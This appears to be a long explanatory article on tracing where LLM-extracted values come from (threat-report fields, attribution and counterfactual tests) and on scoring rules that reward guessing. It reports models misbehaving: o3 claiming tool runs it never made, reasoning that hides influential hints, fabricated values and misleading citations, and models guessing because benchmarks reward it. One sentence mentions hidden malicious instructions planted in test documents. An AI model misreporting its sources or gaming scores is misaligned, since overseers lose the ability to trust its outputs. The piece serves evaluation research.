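| False negative rate | 12/30 = 40% | 1/30 = 3% |

The strict policy's false discovery rate of 36% is the share of its blanks for which a value was available. It missed 16 of the 70 available values, or 23%. A model that never entered None would have a false negative rate of 100%, and its false discovery rate would be undefined because it would have no blanks to divide by.

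Neither rate counts a wrong label, such as "hosting" for a control server, in a field that should have had a label. The false negative rate also doesn't separate overreading from recall or fabrication. Reference answers that accept both a label and None for an ambiguous field make both rates look better, because neither answer can count as an error.

### The Lyceum report without its table

A small test with a real threat report shows how hard it can be to judge an inference against a list of expected answers. *Lyceum .NET DNS Backdoor* (Shivtarkar and Kumar, 2022), published by the security company Zscaler, describes an attack by Lyceum, an Iranian state-sponsored group. A Word document installs a program that lets the attackers run commands on the victim's computer. The program receives the commands through DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses. The report ends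 with a table of eight ATT&CK techniques.

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025), an early version of *Kitten or Panda?* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2026), describes giving GPT-4 the report without that table. The model returned 11 technique identifiers, two of which matched the table. The researchers judged two of the other nine valid and seven false positives.

The table is a poor standard for scoring techniques extracted from the prose, because the prose clearly describes only two of the techniques in the table, running commands and communicating over a standard network protocol. It doesn't describe the malware searching for security software or injecting code into other processes, which the table also lists. Zscaler may have observed these when it ran the malware in its sandbox. A careful human reader with only the prose would have had little basis for more than two matches out of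 eight.

The table also omits a technique that the prose describes. The Word document copies the malware into the Windows Startup folder so it runs whenever the computer restarts. This is T1547, the technique in the example from Cheng and colleagues. GPT-4 based one of its inferences on the Startup folder. Anyone who scored the output against the table alone would mark T1547 as an error, although the sentence about the folder confirms it.

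GPT-4 also returned T1018, the code for looking for other computers on the network. It justified this by what malware generally does, and the researchers called it a false positive. But T1018 is in Zscaler's table, so the published count of two matches may be one too low. The malware may well do this, but the prose doesn't support it. The closest detail is the `ipconfig` command, which displays the infected computer's own network settings.

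The justification for T1547 depends on a detail that another malware report might not contain, whereas the one for T1018 would work equally well for Northmoor's loader or almost any other malicious program. One way to recognise a generalisation is to ask whether its justification would fit another document of the same kind. Inference also requires general knowledge, such as what the Startup folder does, but that knowledge connects something in this report to the value. GPT-4's claim about malware in general needed nothing from the report.

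Generalisations are often right, so a spot check can miss them, as with the journals that a model inferred from an article's subject. They do more damage when somebody analyses the whole database. If a model entered T1018 because malware usually searches for other computers, a researcher's count of the malicious programs that do this will partly reflect the model's assumption.

A model can also draw too strong a conclusion from a detail that is in the input. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found models treating widely available hacking tools as evidence of one particular group. In one example, an AI agent attributed suspicious traffic to the malware QakBot because the indicators looked similar, but the traffic involved IcedID. The evidence was consistent with QakBot but didn't rule out the alternatives. The fake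 invoice in Northmoor's text is weak evidence for Brinelatch for the same reason.

### Opinions turned into facts

A model can go beyond a document without adding any new names or numbers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools that journalists might use to search documents: ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents it receives. The researchers collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from very broad to very specific, and varied how many of the documents each tool received.

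Overall, 30% of the answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. A few answers included fabricated quotations, but most errors were added interpretation. The tools described articles as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the articles supported this. They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers.

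The study covered only 40 answers on one topic, and one person judged them all, so the percentages are rough. The tools also wrote prose, which can include an attribution such as "according to the senator", while a record often has no field for one. If Northmoor had written that one of its analysts suspected Brinelatch, a model could copy the name into the malware family field and leave out that it was only a suspicion. A program that checked whether the name appeared in the text would approve the record.

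Models can also assign a detail to the wrong event. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 threat reports averaging about 3,000 words. The models had to extract the attacking group, the start date of the campaign, the software flaws the group exploited and how it gained access. Reports often mention other groups that used the same methods, or earlier attacks by the same group, and the models confused these with the attack the report was about. In one example, a model extracted everything correctly from a single paragraph but returned additional groups and dates when given the full report. Each of those values was in the text, so a supporting quotation would be easy to find. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to check which attack the quotation described.

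### Strict and permissive extraction

The argument for strict extraction is strongest when software acts on a record without human review. SentinelOne gives the example of a domain in a threat report. A company can block the domain completely if the attackers registered it, but may want to block only the malicious pages if they hijacked a legitimate website. A wrong guess in `is_compromised` could therefore cut employees off from a real business. If the field were left blank, the company would know that somebody needs to check.

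The argument for permissive extraction is that documents leave much unstated. SentinelOne warns that requiring very explicit evidence could leave very little to extract if most of the information is ambiguous. Defenders may also not prepare for a technique that is missing from the record. A person reviewing a list can delete a wrong suggestion more easily than notice a missing one.

Cheng and colleagues measured this trade-off with a system that separates proposing techniques from checking them. A model lists the attackers' actions in a report, and an ordinary program finds the short passage that best matches each action. The model then proposes several techniques for each action. Finally, it compares the passage with the official definition of each technique and scores how well the passage supports it, from 0 to 1. The instructions for this comparison forbid inferences from common knowledge,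 which should exclude justifications like the one GPT-4 gave for T1018. The system keeps techniques that score above a chosen threshold.

They tested the system with GPT-4o on 150 full reports. Precision is the share of returned techniques that are correct, and recall is the share of correct techniques that the system returns.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.525 | About 63–72% | Above 98% |
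| 0.7 | 82% | 95.5% |
| Above 0.75 | Above 90% | Above 75% |

For a report that describes 20 techniques, the system would typically find nearly all of them with a low threshold and add about ten that don't belong. With a high threshold, it might miss as many as five and add one or two. Cheng and colleagues recommend the low threshold when a person reviews the results and the high one when software responds automatically. Because the system has already scored every candidate, a user can change the threshold without running the model again.

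The threshold doesn't transfer well between models. At 0.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 94% but a precision of only 47%, so more than half of the techniques it returned were wrong. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 61% and a recall of 57%. Cheng and colleagues chose 0.7 using the same 150 reports they tested it on, so scores on new reports would probably be somewhat lower.

Some of the conflict between coverage and speculation seems to come from asking a model to do everything at once. When given a single prompt to reason through a report and list its techniques, GPT-4o had 70% precision and 51% recall, both well below the full system's results at 0.7. Without the final check, the system's precision fell from 82% to 56%. Scidonia's second pass also relied on a separate check.

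The check could reject a sound inference that depends on two statements several pages apart, because the model sees only one short passage. The restriction still helped overall on these reports, since both precision and recall fell when the model worked from the whole document.

A single level of strictness is unlikely to suit every field in a record. A file hash has to match the text exactly, but assigning an ATT&CK code nearly always requires some inference. A rule strict enough for hashes would leave the technique field empty for most reports written in ordinary prose.

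## How can one find out where a value came from?

A reviewer who finds "Brinelatch" in Northmoor's record can't tell from the name alone whether the model looked it up, recalled it or guessed it. The saved input and the tool log are a sensible place to start, because searching them takes little effort and may answer the question. If it doesn't, the reviewer has to run the model again on altered inputs or compare its answers across many records.

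### Search the input and the tool log

The search for the value should cover everything the model received, including the address, the links, the markup and any metadata. It should also cover the prompt's instructions, which are easy to overlook. If they contain a sample record with the family "Brinelatch", the model may have copied the name from there.

A value can also appear in an unexpected form. In markup, 18 March 2025 might be `2025-03-18` or `1742256000`, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to that date. A match shows only that the model could have read the value there. If no form of the value turns up, the input probably doesn't state it, though it may still imply it, as the fake invoice implies phishing.

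All of this requires the exact input from the original run. Fetching Northmoor's page again isn't a substitute, because the company may have edited the page or the cleaning program may have changed.

The reviewer should search the tool log for a query containing Northmoor's hash and a response that names Brinelatch. The response matters more than the query. In the Gemma 4 test with honeypot files, reading the two saved lookup pages was enough to show that neither supported the file types in the answer. A log with no lookups rules out a lookup as the source only if the log is complete, and some services may search the web without showing the developer each request. Running the model again with the tools off is a safer check.

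### Remove a source and run the model again

Suppose the record gives the date as "March 2025" and the reviewer suspects that it came from the address. The reviewer can test this by deleting `2025/03` and rerunning the model. If the date field is now empty, the address mattered. If the model still returns March 2025, the markup may contain another copy of the date, the model may have memorized the report, or it may have taken March from the first emails and guessed the year.

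An experiment by Choi shows how easily clues can survive deletion. Choi used a simple classifier to predict the malware family of 300 Windows programs from text extracted from them. When the fields for web addresses, domains and IP addresses were removed, accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 58.0%. For 296 Linux programs, it rose from 82.1% to 82.8%. Choi warns that the classifier may still have used such details, because the programs' other readable text may have contained them too.

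The reviewer should also run each version several times, since a model's output can vary even when the input stays the same. If March 2025 appears in ten of ten runs with the date path and one of ten without it, the path clearly affects the output. If it appears in seven runs with the path and five without it, the evidence for an effect is weak.

### Removing many parts at once

Deleting one sentence at a time is slow for a long document, and it fails when two sentences contain the same fact. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a way to automate the test:

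1. Split the documents in the input into sentences.
2. Make at least 32 versions, each keeping every sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate how likely the model would be to write its original answer.
4. Fit a formula that predicts this likelihood from which sentences are present.

The formula has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, *b* is a constant, *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight *w*ᵢ is that sentence's score. If Northmoor's address were one of the "sentences", and including it raised the probability of "March 2025" from 5% to 95%, the left side would go from about −2.9 to 2.9 and the address would score about 5.9. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 versions were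 enough for one example with 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original answer became. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives, such as deleting sentences one by one or measuring the model's internal attention to each sentence. They also hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as most influential more than 95% of the time.

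The method needs a lot of computation and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces information through long conversations with AI agents, reports that each ContextCite call takes 64 passes through the model, compared with one for methods based on attention. Repeated facts also disrupt evaluations that accept only one location as the correct source, according to *One Fact, Many Places* (2026).

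Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the method to reveal recall as well, because no part of the input should get a high score if the model relied on its training. But a sentence the model read can also get a low score if the model already knew its content, because the model still knows it after the sentence is deleted.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four context attribution methods by controlling what models knew. They trained three models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with three passages from that set and three from other documents. After the training, three of the methods, including ContextCite, tended to give passages lower scores. When Trinh and colleagues used the scores to sort passages by whether the model had trained on them, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared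 with 50% by chance.

That result is slightly less damaging than it looks. The labels recorded where the passages came from, not whether the model used them, and a model can read a passage even if it saw the same text in training. However, a test that labelled the model's behaviour directly, and used replacement rather than removal, gave much the same result.

### Replace the source with a false one

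If the reviewer changes `2025/03` to `2025/04` in the address, an answer of April shows that the model took the month from there, while an answer of March shows that it came from somewhere else. Willison's altered addresses were an informal version of this test. Replacing the date is more informative than removing it because a model that recalls the month from training should give a different answer from one that takes it from the address.

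In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the test on hundreds of answers. They gave six open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, factual questions and passages that helped answer them. When a number, usually a year, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked again. After one edit, a model wrote that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967. This combines the real day with the false year, so the model had clearly used the passages. But the same model kept the correct year, 1977, for the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, although the passages now gave 1952, so it had answered that question from memory.

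Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the values came from memory, depending on the model. The rate tended to rise with size among the five models from the same family. All six models are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the models that companies now use for extraction.

Abbas and colleagues also used these labels to test, on one of the models, how well ContextCite's scores separated remembered values from values read in the passages. ContextCite scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

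Their first attempt contained a mistake that a reviewer could easily repeat. They changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and they counted its answer as memory. Correcting this cut the measured rate for one model from 18.7% to 8.2%. In Northmoor's case, changing the address but leaving the date in the markup would produce the same error.

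The false value also has to be believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, their 14-billion-parameter model kept the original in 8.5% of cases, compared with 17.6% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. A model has good reason to reject a nineteenth-century date for the iPhone, so such a rejection is weak evidence of how it would treat a normal page. For Northmoor, April is a better replacement than February, because the text says that the first emails arrived on 3 March. To test the title, the reviewer could change "targets" in the slug to "hits", which is just as plausible and easy to spot in the output.

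The same model sometimes reported the false date but added a warning about it. When told that the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, it gave that year and added that the source might contain an error. Such warnings appeared in about a quarter of its answers. An extraction form with only a date field would hide them, so the reviewer should let the model add a comment during the test.

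The reviewer can make the same kind of edit to a lookup by replacing the database's response with one that gives a different family, then see whether the record changes.

Replacement shows only what the model does with a false source, and a model that had read the true date might still reject a false one. It is also a mistake to assume that a model recalled a value just because it could have. One of the models could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it followed the false passage when it had one. Asking a model about Northmoor's report without supplying the report therefore shows what it knows, but not what it used to fill in the record.

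### Use documents that the model can't remember

When a model recalls a value, the input contains no source for a reviewer to delete or edit. The reviewer can instead look for recall by comparing the model's accuracy on different collections of documents.

One collection should contain unpublished private reports. A model can infer a month from the address of such a report, but it can't have learned the report's contents in training, and a public database probably has no entry for its hash. The other should contain public reports that appeared after the model's training data ended. A database may cover those, but the model can't have learned them in training either. If accuracy stays high on both collections, the model is probably inferring the values. If it stays high on the new public reports but drops on the private ones, lookup is more likely. Lower accuracy on both than on older public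 reports suggests recall.

A recent publication date doesn't always rule out recall. A report published last week may describe an attack that newspapers covered two years ago, and a model could recall the malware family from that coverage. The collections also need to be similar in other respects, since new malware may be harder to identify for reasons unrelated to memory. Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same model before and after it trained on the documents, which few users of a commercial service could do.

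### Work out how much a correct answer proves

A model that guesses will sometimes be right, so its accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is to give every record the most common answer and count the matches. Another baseline is to shuffle the model's answers among the records and count the matches again, as Thelwall did with universities.

The baseline also shows how much one correct value should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose there are two possibilities: the model had a genuine route to the value (inference, lookup or recall), or it guessed. By Bayes' rule, once the reviewer learns that the value is correct:

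odds of a genuine route = prior odds × P(correct | genuine route) / P(correct | guess)

The prior odds are the reviewer's estimate before checking whether the value is correct. The fraction is the chance of being right by a genuine route divided by the chance of being right by guessing. Suppose a genuine route gives the right answer 90% of the time. The table starts from two priors, even odds and odds of 1 to 4 against a genuine route.

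| Value | Chance of a lucky guess | Odds multiply by | Genuine route, from even odds | Genuine route, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 30% | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| Malware family | 10% | 9 | 90% | 69% |
| Full SHA-256 hash | 1 in 2²⁵⁶ | About 10⁷⁷ | Practically certain | Practically certain |

The 30% for the year is close to GPT-4o mini's score on uncited articles in Thelwall's study, so a correct year is weak evidence. A reviewer who already doubted the model should still think it probably guessed. The 10% for the family is close to the 10.5% share that the most common family had in one test of Choi's Windows programs. Among the Linux programs, the most common family made up 15.4%, which lowers the multiplier from 9 to about 6. Choi also limited the number of samples collected from each family, so the most common family could have a larger share elsewhere.

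These chances are averages, and an individual correct value may be much stronger or weaker evidence against guessing. A model that always guesses "Mirai" is right whenever the answer is Mirai, so a correct "Mirai" is no evidence that the model didn't guess. A correct "Brinelatch" is strong evidence that it didn't, because few models would choose such a rare name by default.

Several records can provide stronger evidence than one. If the records are independent, four correct years multiply the odds of a genuine route by 3⁴, or 81. A wrong year multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, so four right and one wrong multiply them by about 12. But the records are often not independent. If all the reports come from 2025, a model that always answers "2025" will get every one right.

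A correct value doesn't show which source the model used. No model would guess all 256 bits of the hash, but it might have copied them from the input, found them in a database or memorised them from a web page. A correct answer multiplies the odds of lookup over recall by the ratio of their accuracies. If each would be right 90% of the time, that ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the odds don't change. Even if recall were right only 60% of the time, the odds in favour of lookup would rise by only half. The tool log is far better evidence of whether the model looked the value up.

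### Repeat the question

A model that invents a value may invent a different one next time. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) based a test on this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had models list titles of computer science papers and books, then asked each model in three separate sessions who wrote each one. The models often gave inconsistent authors for titles that didn't exist, and GPT-4 often named the right authors for real ones.

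Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. For "Brinelatch", a reviewer could turn off the model's tools and ask in several new sessions who first described the family and what it does. Consistent answers would suggest the model had learned about it. Asking only "Is this Brinelatch?" would be a weaker test, since a model can easily answer yes every time.

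A model that gives the same answer every time may be repeating a common misconception it learned, or making the same guess each time. A model may also change its answer even when its input contains the evidence. Choi ran three models ten times on the same material from 59 programs, asking each time for one of four labels, such as "benign" or "malicious". The label stayed the same in all ten runs for 63% to 93% of the programs, depending on the model and type of program.

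### What the tests should show for Northmoor

The table gives the results that each route should produce. The first column concerns the month and the others concern the malware family.

| Test | Month inferred from the address | Family looked up | Family recalled | Family guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the page, address and markup | `2025/03` in the address | No match | No match | No match |
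| Read the tool log | Nothing needed | A response that names Brinelatch | No such response | No such response |
| Remove a source | Month disappears without the date path | Name disappears without the tool | Name may disappear without the ports and the invoice | No consistent effect |
| Replace a source | `2025/04` gives April | A false response gives a false family | Details of another famous attack may give its family | No consistent effect |
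| Try private reports | Still accurate | Usually blank | Blank or wrong | Right only by luck |
| Repeat the run | Stable | Stable unless the database changes | Usually stable | Varies, unless the model has a favourite guess |

The "recalled" and "guessed" columns are the hardest to tell apart, because neither route leaves a trace in the input or the log. The best evidence of recall would be a rare name together with consistent answers to related questions. A value can also come from two routes at once. A model that remembers Brinelatch may still look up the hash, and turning off the tool then wouldn't change the record. The lookup would still support the name, even if the model would have produced it without the tool.

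### Why asking the model isn't enough

Asking the model where it got the value is quick, but the answer may be false. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code with a tool it didn't have. OpenAI later tested o3 with broken browsing tools and found similar false claims.

Tool use at least leaves a log that one can check against the model's account. No such record exists for what a model took from its input or its training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

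Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints such as a suggested answer or a clue in the question's metadata. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hints that had influenced them 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. A model's company and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

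An extraction program usually keeps only the model's final answer, so a reader learns even less about where a value came from. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the answer didn't mention the hint, and in 11.8% the reasoning didn't mention it either.

A model asked afterwards to explain its output can invent an explanation. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The models then usually left Einstein off the list. When asked why, they disclosed plausible inserted reasons like this one in 14.2% to 70.9%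 of cases, depending on the model. They disclosed absurd ones, such as hatred of humans, in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. When they didn't disclose the inserted reason, they typically gave a respectable one instead, such as wanting to represent a variety of fields.

The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. Hao and colleagues report asking a follow-up question about every list with an inserted reason, but 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists in the plausible condition still contained the expected item, so the model had no omission to explain in those cases. This problem can't explain the results of the two Qwen models, which nearly always followed the inserted sentence.

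*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as a failure, because reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it. In one example, a model reached the hinted answer by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. The written steps may have led to the answer, which is a fair defence of the reasoning, but this doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know that the hint was the source.

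A citation is also a statement about where a value came from, and it can be just as misleading. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, the four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the values they had answered from memory, about as often as to values from the passages. Those remembered values had been edited out of the passages, so every such citation pointed to text that gave a different number. Searching the cited passage for the value would have exposed the problem. On a normal page, the passage contains the true value, so the same search would find a match and the citation would look sound even if the model had answered from memory.

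A model's explanation is still useful for choosing what to test. If the explanation is that the month came from Northmoor's address, the reviewer can change the path to `2025/04` and see whether the answer becomes April.

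## How should a correct but unsupported value be scored?

An evaluator who knows where each value in Northmoor's record came from still has to decide how many points to give it. Suppose the analyst's form has ten fields. The text contains the values for seven of them: the number of organisations targeted, their sector, the delivery method, the lure, the date of the first emails, the type of malware and the file hash. It doesn't contain the title, the month of publication or the malware family.

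One model fills in all ten fields. It takes the title and month from the web address, correctly, and fabricates the family, "Emotet", which is wrong. A more cautious model fills in the seven stated fields and leaves the other three empty. Which model looks better depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Fills all ten | Leaves three empty |
|---|---|---|
| Document support: a value earns a point if the text states it, and an empty field earns one if the text has no value | 7/10 | 10/10 |
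| Truth: a value earns a point if it is true, and an empty field earns nothing | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Both: a value earns a point if it is true and the text or address supports it, and an empty field earns one if neither supports a value | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Stated fields only: the evaluator ignores the other three | 7/7 | 7/7 |

The third rule favours the first model only because it treats the address as part of the input. If the evaluator had only the text, the third rule would give the same scores as the first. If the first model had guessed "Brinelatch" instead of "Emotet", its truth score would rise to 10/10 and its other scores would stay the same, so only the truth rule rewards a lucky guess.

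### Two benchmarks named ExtractBench

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 share the name ExtractBench, and both expect an empty field where the document has no value. The first (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), from the company Contextual AI, contains 35 PDFs, including résumés, loan agreements and company filings. It distinguishes three states of a field: present (it has a value), null (it is explicitly empty) and missing (the output doesn't contain it). Leaving out a field that has a value in the reference answer counts as an omission, and giving any value where the reference answer is null counts as a hallucination.

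Ferguson and colleagues describe such a hallucination as fabricated information. But the rule compares only the model's answer with the reference answer, so it would give the same label to "Emotet" and to the title that the model read in Northmoor's address. Ferguson and colleagues separate hallucinations from omissions because a hallucination may put false information into a database and an omission loses true information, but a correct title causes neither problem.

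The paper doesn't report how often models filled in null fields. Its results mostly reflect invalid output, since the six models tested produced valid output in only 107 of 210 attempts. An invalid output failed every field, so the overall pass rate was 4.6%, compared with 72.9% for the valid outputs alone. The prompt was to extract "all the required information" and didn't mention null, so a model that filled in a null field wasn't clearly disobeying it.

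The second benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, and their prompts for general-purpose models asked for null where a document had no value. They score a single-valued field as follows, and treat a field that the output omits as empty:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Score |
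|---|---|---|
| Value | Matching value | Correct |
| Value | Different value, or empty | Error |
| Empty | Empty | Correct |
| Empty | Any value | Error |

An error lowers both precision and recall, because each single-valued field counts towards both. The model that filled in all ten of Northmoor's fields would score 70% on both, and the cautious model would score 100%.

Every error lowers the score by the same amount, so a model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to match the reference, including "empty" as a possible answer. Suppose a smudged box on a form has a 40% chance of containing "1955" and a 30% chance of being blank. If no other reading is more likely, entering "1955" gives the best expected score, even though it will be wrong 60% of the time.

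One of their examples shows how the rule treats a plausible inference. A health insurance statement lists claims under headings such as "Approves" and "Denies". Each claim has a service line whose status field is blank. One system copied "APPROVES" from an approved claim into that field, while GPT-5.4 Nano filled the same field with the "Denies" heading. Each answer counts as one error, although the first matches the claim's status and the second contradicts it.

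Zhang and colleagues say the characteristic failure on dense forms is filling in blank fields. Scores on dense documents ranged from 54.4% to 95.5%, but they don't isolate this error because they also reflect misread values and documents for which a system returned nothing, which score zero. Across all documents, LlamaIndex's own best product scored 95.6% and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.6%.

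The reference answers could also contain values that the documents lack. For many of the real documents, a value became a candidate reference answer if several extraction systems agreed on it, and human reviewers concentrated on the disagreements. If every system recalled the same well-known fact, the reference could include it even though the document didn't state it, and a model that correctly left the field empty would lose a point. This is less likely for the 169 scanned forms, because a person checked every field.

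### Ignoring extra values or forbidding them

A value may be absent from the reference answers because the document lacks it, or because the annotators never labelled that field. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) tested five small open models on receipts and forms. One of the collections labels only the company, date, address and total on each receipt. A model that also returns a phone number printed on the receipt has made no mistake, so Anvari scores only the labelled fields.

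The drawback is that a model can add any number of invented fields without losing points, and Anvari warns against reading the scores as a measure of hallucination. In one case, text-recognition software misread the date 7/6/2016 as "7/0z018", and a model returned the plausible date 7/02/2018. This counted as an error only because the date was a labelled field.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They asked models 3,000 questions about invented people, companies, places and other things, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The right response was to decline, and any specific answer counted as a hallucination. They told the model that labelled the answers to apply this rule even to a guess that "might accidentally be correct".

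The rule is reasonable for invented subjects, because a model can't have learned about them and could be right only by luck. For real subjects, Lu and colleagues used three labels (correct, hallucination and refusal), so a correct answer from memory earned credit. Extraction usually involves real subjects, so the three labels suit it better.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) applies the strict rule to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model might well be able to answer them, but the paper supplies no supporting text, so every answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one. This tests whether a model declines to answer without evidence, and the paper presents the result that way.

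Lu and colleagues also found that models guessed more often when a simple mathematical formula could roughly convert their internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. The formula worked well for a landmark's country and less well for a company's chief executive. For real subjects, answers were also more often correct on questions where the formula worked well. A benchmark with many fields like "country" would therefore probably show a larger gap between scores for truth and scores for support.

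### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Scoring rules can also change how models behave, because developers train and select models to do well on benchmarks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason why hallucinations persist. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

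*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Declining to answer scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Even a day picked at random earns a small fraction of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that signals uncertainty and one that always guesses. The second scores higher, so a developer who goes by the score will prefer it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

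They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew and to give just the day and month. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The request closely resembles a date field in an extraction form.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then:

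*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. Applied to the truth of Northmoor's ten fields, the rule gives these scores:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong value | Fills all ten | Leaves three empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
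| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) The cautious model scores higher if the penalty for a wrong value is more than two points, because the first model gained two points from the address.

The argument applies only partly to extraction. In both ExtractBench benchmarks, the reference answer can be null, so leaving a field empty is sometimes correct. Under Zhang and colleagues' scoring, guessing still raises the expected score when a document contains a value that the model can't find or read, as with the smudged box.

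The penalty also discourages false values rather than unsupported ones. A model that recalls "Brinelatch" and has a 95% chance of being right should enter it even at a threshold of 0.9. To discourage recall, an evaluator has to count a value as correct only if the input supports it.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about benchmarks and identifies a second incentive. Developers often train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks would leave that incentive in place. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes more optimistically that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

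Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that they also stated thresholds to four leading models. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

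Moon ran a larger test on 12 versions of four small open models, using 1,000 short factual questions. With a threshold of 0.75 and no further instruction, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" for a subset of 500 questions, and the average share of declined questions rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

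The models had therefore responded to the wording of the options and barely to the penalty. They also did badly when Moon told them the probability that a given answer was correct and asked whether to give it, which removed the need to judge their own confidence. These models are much smaller than those Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the threshold. Still, many empty fields aren't good evidence that a model has taken its chance of being right into account, because a single line in the prompt may have produced them.

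Better benchmarks might still reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues mainly address what developers optimise over many rounds of training, while Moon's main test changed only the prompt. Moon did train one model to follow thresholds, but it didn't apply them consistently to values absent from its training.

### Noticing that a value is missing

A penalty can help only if the model can tell that the document lacks a value. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability by giving 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

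The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the code. Three models also had to find lines that the researchers had added instead of removed. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions.

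Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, because a removed line leaves no text to attend to. When they put a marker such as "missing line" in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

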